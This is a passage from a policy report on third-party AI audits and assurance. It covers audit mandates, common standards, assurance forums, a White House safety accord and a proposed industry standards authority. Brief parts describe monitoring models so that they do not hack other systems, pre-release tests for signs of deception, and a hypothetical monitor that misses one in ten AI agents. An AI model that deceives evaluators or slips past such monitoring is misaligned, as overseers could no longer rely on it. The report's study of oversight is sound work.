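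Supporters of early mandates reply that waiting could go on indefinitely, because firms do not train auditors without clients and experts learn what a good audit requires partly by doing bad ones. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition told the same hearing that AB 1405 was "a good first step" and compared the registered auditors to financial auditors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that California's laws were groundwork for later audit requirements, and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If she is right, assessors already have a reason to train people before the law requires anyone to hire them.

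Experience elsewhere gives some support to both sides. When the EU tightened its rules for medical devices, too few notified bodies were ready, and in 2023 it had to postpone deadlines to keep existing devices on the market. The AI Act was delayed for a similar reason, since its standards were not ready in time for its deadlines. But the deadlines also pushed the standards bodies to begin work that companies might never have funded otherwise.

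New York City's hiring law supports waiting for better standards less than it may appear to. Its main problem was that many employers posted no audit. Better standards would have improved the audits that took place but would have done little to get more employers to post one.

Whether a mandate is practical depends heavily on how many organisations it covers. Suppose ten frontier developers each need two assessments a year, and each assessment occupies six people for three months. That is 360 person-months of work, enough to employ 30 people full-time. Finding 30 qualified people would be hard but possible. If 5,000 hospitals each needed two people for one month a year, the work would take more than 800 full-time people, and a law that required it from next January would mostly produce paperwork rather than careful assessments. The case for an early mandate is therefore much stronger for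 frontier developers, which are few, rich and potentially very dangerous, than for every organisation that uses AI.

The Illinois law fits this reasoning fairly well. It covers a handful of companies and gives them about 18 months to prepare. Its auditors can begin with factual questions that need no agreed theory of AI safety, such as whether a promised test took place. Readers may wrongly take "substantially complied" to mean that the models are safe. Audits also begin on the day California's criteria for IVOs are due and a year before the deadline for California's register, so developers will have to choose their first auditors without much help from either.

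The FRONTIER Act would start the hardest assessments only when a qualified assessor exists. This avoids an impossible deadline, but it lets the Commerce Department prevent the assessments altogether by never granting a licence. Congress's audit office would report every year on the number of IVOs and what keeps others out, which would at least make such a delay visible. It would be safer to require the department to license someone or assess the developers itself by a fixed date. The simpler yearly audit would begin a year after enactment whether or not anyone had been licensed, and the firms that did it could gain the experience they need to apply for a licence.

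## Bringing the parties to agreement

Auditors of frontier developers in Illinois will have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", so somebody has to settle those standards before the first audits begin in 2028. The rest of the market has a similar problem. Groves and colleagues describe work on AI assurance as fragmented and "largely ad hoc". A hospital and an AI vendor, for example, may have to decide for themselves what an audit is, what the assessor can see and what the report should contain.

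### What needs a common rule

Common rules are most useful to people who rely on an assessment but had no part in negotiating it. They also help parties too weak to get fair terms alone. Five subjects seem to need such rules. Nobody appears to have measured who would gain or lose, so the last two columns are inferences from each party's interests.

| Subject | Example of a common rule | Who gains | Who loses |
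|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | An "audit" always means a check against stated criteria | Buyers who compare offers | Firms that sell a light review as an audit |
| Minimum practice | Assessors keep their evidence and disclose their ties to the client | Careful assessors, and buyers who cannot judge the work | Firms that win clients by doing less, and vendors that now pay them |
| Access | Vendors show assessors their test results and records of changes | Assessors and small customers | Developers with secrets to protect or faults to hide |
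| Reporting | Every report names the version tested and any access the vendor refused | Readers outside the engagement | Vendors that advertise a narrow audit as a general one |
| Recognition across borders | One country accepts tests done in another | Vendors that sell in several countries | Local assessors, who lose repeat work |

Vocabulary is probably the easiest subject to agree on, although people use a wide range of terms. According to *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, many different activities could be called "third party risk assessment". For *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a Partnership on AI report, Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. Most said that "AI assurance" was not a widely used term in developing countries, where people speak of "responsible AI", "AI compliance" or "AI trust and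 safety". A glossary that translates between these terms would be enough, and people could keep using their own.

A minimum standard of practice would stop superficial audits from undercutting careful ones, but it would also raise the lowest price. Desai warns that if assurance becomes too expensive for smaller developers, it will leave gaps in the market. The minimum should therefore depend on the risk, since a shop's chatbot does not need the same audit as a sepsis model.

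Unequal bargaining power makes access harder to negotiate. The European think tank interface notes that car manufacturers can usually demand extensive certification from their suppliers, whereas start-ups that build on a large company's AI model often have to "take it or leave it". It considers the cost of an outside assessment minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training. A common rule could get small companies evidence they could never obtain alone.

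Recognizing assessments across borders could save vendors a lot of money. Suppose a vendor sells in four countries, each of which requires an $80,000 assessment, and 70% of the work is the same everywhere. Four separate assessments cost $320,000. If the countries accepted one another's results for the shared part, the vendor would pay $56,000 for that part once and $24,000 for each local part, or $152,000 in total. Assessors would lose the $168,000 difference, so some may oppose the change. The vendor might also take the shared part to the most lenient country, which is why recognition depends on a minimum standard of practice.

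Assessors can compete on most other things, including price, speed, software, specialist knowledge and methods of testing. Using different methods also helps to catch more faults. If a test finds 80% of serious faults, a second assessor who uses the same test will probably miss the same 20%, but with an equally good, unrelated method the two together miss only about 4%. A general forum should also let people who know where a system will be used choose its pass marks. Doctors and nurses, for example, are better placed than an AI industry group to decide how many false sepsis alarms a ward can tolerate.

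### The forums

Several groups are already working on common rules. Some bring together governments, assessors and buyers. Frontier developers have their own association, an accord with the White House and a plan for a new standards authority.

| Forum | Who convenes it | Who sits on it | Who pays | What it has produced | What binds members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Assurance Consortium | BCS, with government support | Professional, industry and government bodies | Unclear | A plan for its first year | Nothing yet; its code of ethics will be voluntary |
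| Partnership on AI's working group | Partnership on AI | 21 people from companies, assessors, non-profits and the UK government | Partnership on AI, which companies and foundations fund | Advice for reports on demand, assessors and developing economies | Nothing |
| ISO and IEC | The two standards bodies | Experts chosen by national standards bodies | National members, and employers who lend their experts | ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | Contracts, accreditation rules or laws that refer to a standard |
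| AI Evaluator Forum | Evaluation groups | Evaluation groups | Unclear | Shared minimum conditions for evaluations | Members' own commitments |
| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Its members | Reports on members' practices | Nothing |
| White House accord | The US president | Six AI companies | Each company pays for its own checks | Four layers of control | A public promise |
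| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Undecided | Probably the industry | Nothing yet | Undecided |

The British consortium, launched in June 2026, follows the government's decision to improve the quality of assessors by starting with people rather than methods or firms. BCS chairs it and leads the work on professional skills. The National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead on measurement, and techUK runs the group that represents industry. The consortium has three tasks for its first year, all proposed by the government: a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills that assurance jobs require, and a list of the information that assessors need from clients.

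The list of information may be the most useful of the three for a hospital. An assessor could use it to show a reluctant vendor that asking for change records is normal, and the hospital could copy it into its contract. But the list is voluntary, so the vendor could still refuse. None of the three tasks covers reporting or recognition abroad.

techUK wants to represent both the companies that build assurance tools and those that buy AI. These companies know what is practical, but they also pay for assessments or sell them, and patients and job applicants have no place in techUK's description of the consortium.

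Partnership on AI has a working group drawn from a wider range of organisations, including Microsoft, Mastercard, Credo AI, Mozilla, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and two parts of the British government. One member also works on European standards. The group's questions for 2026 are what a working assurance system requires, whom it leaves out, why anyone should trust assessors, what creates demand, and how to keep checking AI after its release. Partnership on AI plans to turn the answers into a roadmap for policymakers.

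No one on the list works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, so the group can discuss what assessors need from those companies without being influenced by them. However, it cannot commit the companies to providing what assessors need.

Standards bodies have more formal procedures. A draft international standard normally needs the approval of two-thirds of the participating national members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. This makes it hard for one company to write the rules alone. The process is also slow, and companies that can lend staff for several years have more influence than a patients' group that cannot. The resulting standard is voluntary until a contract or law refers to it.

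Evaluators can agree on some rules without waiting for anyone else. The AI Evaluator Forum takes this approach, with minimum conditions that evaluation groups share. If a developer wants to forbid publication of unfavorable results, one evaluator that refuses may lose the work to another. If all the evaluators the developer trusts refuse, the developer has to drop the condition or go without a credible evaluation. The agreement fails if a new firm accepts the developer's terms and customers cannot tell the difference, so buyers and regulators need to know what the minimum conditions are.

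Frontier developers compare practices through the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how members can use outside assessors when they measure a model's dangerous abilities and when they check whether their safeguards work. It recommends such assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when to use them.

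### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
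2. **An internal check.** A team inside the company confirms that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external check.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. **Oversight by the board.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the people responsible for the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

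This division of work is sensible because if engineers overlook a gap in the monitoring, three other groups have a chance to notice it, and the outside assessor has someone to report to besides the managers who run the controls. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The main criticism is still Desai's, that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence means. A developer that gave six specialists access to its internal models for three months could announce that it had met the third layer, but so could one that paid the consultants who designed its controls to read its policies for a week.

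Nobody can force a company to keep the promise either. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A board with the power to see the assessors' reports could partly make up for the lack of enforcement.

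The signatories disagree with some of the accord's supporters about how much it achieves. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, both called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) thinks Sacks treated the matter as settled. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but sees unanswered questions about how to govern frontier AI.

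The companies could answer some of those questions at the promised meetings. Within a few months, they could publish a definition of independence, qualifications for assessors and a standard report format, because none of these requires new science. But if the companies write these rules alone, they will be setting the standards for their own assessors.

### A self-regulator for frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a more ambitious arrangement on 14 July. He wanted a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

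The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes the AI version, in which developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release and the body would test it for dangerous skills in biology and cyberattacks and for signs of deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, no developer could release a frontier model in the United States without going through it. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power.

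The plan changed several times over the next few months:

- **July.** The White House considered a proposal based on FINRA, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.
- **Early September.** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September.
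- **Late September.** The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. They then planned a private body without it, as Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports.

The companies hoped to launch this authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had considered several well-known people to run it. It would reportedly set standards for pre-release testing, incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors. There was no sign of a launch by early December.

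Without government backing, the authority would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. A broker that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA by law, so expulsion can end its business, whereas a developer expelled from a private AI authority could keep selling its models. FINRA also needs federal approval for its rules, but the founders of a private authority could weaken its rules whenever they agreed to.

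The authority could still be useful. The three founders know more about frontier models than almost anyone else, and they could start much sooner than Congress could pass a law. If they all accepted the same certified auditors, a company could not easily hire a more lenient one. Large customers could also refuse to buy from developers that did not join.

Some other AI companies object to the idea. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

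Cohere would benefit from lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable. If the required tests cost $5 million per model, testing one model would take 0.01% of yearly revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 5% for a company with $100 million. The authority could reduce this problem by charging in proportion to revenue and giving small developers a vote on the rules.

#### Independence, secrets and allies

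Industry funding creates the same conflict of interest as having a vendor pay its own auditor. FINRA tries to limit this conflict by giving public members more board seats than industry members. But the public members may also develop conflicts of interest, and the board can gradually lose sight of the public's priorities.

The Council on Foreign Relations recommends funding different parts of AI assurance from different sources. AI companies could pay for the shared equipment that runs the tests, but they should not fund the people who decide what "safe" means. A separate organisation would carry out the evaluations. This would let the industry bear much of the cost without buying influence over the standards, although somebody else would have to pay for setting them.

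Secrecy would be a bigger problem than it is for FINRA. A body with early access to every leading model would be an attractive target for spies, and its findings could help an attacker. If intelligence agencies controlled the body to protect those secrets, the public would learn little from it. If they stayed out, the tests might miss dangers that only the agencies understand.

Other countries may not accept the results either. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo have little reason to let an American body funded by American companies decide which models are safe for their citizens. Testing before release would also miss incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

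*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes Elon Musk's proposal that developers test one another's models, including those of three or four leading Chinese companies. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a good reason to look for them. They also have a reason to exaggerate what they find and to learn secrets during the tests, so a neutral party would have to confirm their results.

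In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. In October, Britain's AI Security Institute offered to help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and said it was not trying to impose requirements (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). Developers may speak more openly to an adviser than to a regulator, but they can ignore the adviser's recommendations.

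### What should follow a bad result

An agreement about assessors does little good if companies can ignore the assessors' findings. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology two weeks before the accord, Miranda Bogen and two colleagues warn that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

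Bogen told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She listed other requirements, including measurement standards, ways to tell the right outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies, and a clear division of responsibilities.

The accord provides some of these, such as a division of responsibilities and a promise to work on standards. But a failed check is reported to the company's own board. Suppose an assessor finds that a developer's monitoring misses one in ten of its AI agents, and the directors postpone the repair until after a product launch. None of the four layers gives a customer or a government the right to know about the fault or object to the delay.

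Rubio-Licht argues that a developer that fails should have to make the model safe or not release it. Enforcing this would require a law or a contract. OpenAI has backed one possible law, the FRONTIER Act, which would let officials suspend a model in an emergency. An industry authority could adopt a milder rule sooner, such as a duty to report a serious fault to every member and the government within three days.

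### Who is missing

Developing countries have very little part in writing these rules, although their people use AI heavily. Dias cites figures showing that India accounts for 16% of ChatGPT's visitors and Brazil for 5.8%, which puts them second and third after the United States. Nobody on Partnership on AI's working group appears to represent an organisation based in a developing country, and all six companies in the White House accord are American.

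Their absence affects which harms assessors look for. A common test of bias in language models, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, covers race, religion, gender, disability and several other characteristics, but not caste, a common basis for discrimination in India. A hiring chatbot could pass every part of the test and still favour applicants whose surnames suggest a high caste.

Before Indian evaluators could test a model, they had to adapt the test, which took much more than translation. They checked the questions by hand and removed, changed or added some. Human annotators confirmed that the questions made sense in India. The team used automated translation to put the questions into seven languages, and other people then checked the translations. The evaluators also developed new ways to score the answers.

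An average score can also hide poor performance in one language. Suppose a hospital chatbot gives wrong answers to 2% of questions in English and 15% in Hindi. In a test with 950 English questions and 50 Hindi ones, it would be wrong less than 3% of the time. At a hospital where half the patients write in Hindi, it would be wrong 8.5% of the time. A common reporting rule requiring separate results for each language would reveal the difference and add little work.

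Rich countries may also write rules that require equipment assessors elsewhere don't have. According to a study that Dias cites, the United States has 75% of the world's clusters of the chips used to train and run AI, and China has 15%. Only 33 countries have data centres that can do this work. If a standard required assessors to ask a chatbot 200 questions ten times each in all 22 of India's official languages, the chatbot would produce 44,000 answers, and someone would have to pay for the computing and the reviewers. A small Indian assessor might then lose the work to a foreign firm that knows less about caste.

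Developing countries also disagree with one another about what matters most, so one delegate for the "Global South" could not represent all of them. AI-assisted fraud is a major concern in Southeast Asia. Pacific Island nations worry about the environment and about who controls data in indigenous languages. Many African governments want more computing power and better datasets so that people can use AI at all.

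Dias recommends that countries choose what to check based on their own assessment of the risks, and cooperate with one another and with richer countries. A common rule could set a procedure without fixing every test. For example, it could require assessors to ask local people which forms of discrimination matter and explain how the test covers them. Assessors following this rule would identify caste in India and might identify something quite different in Brazil.

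Smaller developers, patients, workers and Chinese companies are also missing from most of the forums. Chinese developers matter because American companies have a reason to say that safety puts them at a disadvantage if they are the only ones following a rule. Patients and workers know about harms that a technical test can miss, but few can attend months of meetings without pay. A forum that wants their advice should pay them for it, as companies pay the staff they send.

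### A practical order of work

The following order is an inference from the experience of these forums and earlier schemes, and no forum has adopted it. It starts with rules that impose little burden and leaves the hardest negotiations until there is evidence to settle them.

1. **Choose one service.** A group of hospitals, vendors, assessors and patients could begin with accuracy tests for clinical software. It would collect the contracts and reports already in use and write down where they use the same word differently.
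2. **Agree on the report.** Every report would state the same basic facts, including who paid and any access the vendor refused. Assessors already know these facts, so the rule needs no new tests.
3. **Try it on real systems.** Two assessors would examine the same system separately. Singapore's pilot has already shown that a neutral organiser can match companies with testers.
4. **Settle access and independence.** The trials would show which records the assessors needed and which requests exposed secrets for little benefit.
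5. **Put the rules into contracts.** Public hospitals and insurers could require them, which would bind vendors without a new law.
6. **Recognise results abroad.** Two countries could watch each other's assessors at work before they accept each other's reports.
7. **Write the proven parts into law.** The law would need a review date, because AI systems will change.

The trials in the third step would also show how vague the rules are. Suppose two assessors each judge whether a vendor meets 40 requirements, and they agree on 34, or 85%. That figure overstates their consistency, because if each passes the vendor on 80% of the requirements, they would agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). They have covered 17 of the 32 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.53.

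The six disagreements are the most useful result, since they probably point to requirements that need clearer wording. Two assessors can agree because they both missed the same fault. The organisers could test for this by planting a few known faults in the system and counting how many each assessor finds.

Frontier developers have limited time to follow this order. Auditors need a draft standard by about the middle of 2027 if they are to try it out before the Illinois audits begin. California's planned working groups could help write it.

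### Signs of failure and success

The industry can control a forum even if nobody breaks the forum's rules. One warning sign is a standard that every founding member already meets when it is published. Another is a draft that becomes weaker after private comments from the companies it covers. A forum can make such changes easier to notice by publishing its funding sources, each draft and the comments on it.

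Rival labels are another danger. If a weak vendor has a 30% chance of earning any one of four labels, and the chances are independent, it has a 76% chance of earning at least one. Buyers who see only that label cannot tell whether the vendor failed to earn any of the others. Competition between labels does no harm if they all meet the same minimum and vendors are required to disclose their failures, which they have little reason to do voluntarily.

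A forum can also adopt a standard too soon. This has probably happened if nearly every company passes while serious incidents continue, or if assessors spend their time on required tests that no longer fit the systems in use. A short standard for reports is safer to adopt early than a detailed test for AI agents. The forum can give each test an expiry date, so members have to decide whether to keep it.

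The number of signatories or certificates is a poor measure of success, because a weak rule attracts more of both. A forum could instead measure:

- how often two assessors reach the same conclusion about the same system
- how many planted faults they find
- how long it takes an assessor to get the access it needs
- how many companies publish an unfavourable report, and how many fix the fault by the date they promised
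- how many buyers in other countries accept a report without repeating the work
- how well a system's test results match its performance a year later

For the sepsis model, a hospital could calculate the last of these from its own records. If the assessor reported an AUROC of 0.82 and the hospital measures 0.80 after a year, the assessment was useful. If the hospital measures 0.65, the forum should find out whether the patients changed, the vendor updated the model, or the assessor followed a bad rule.
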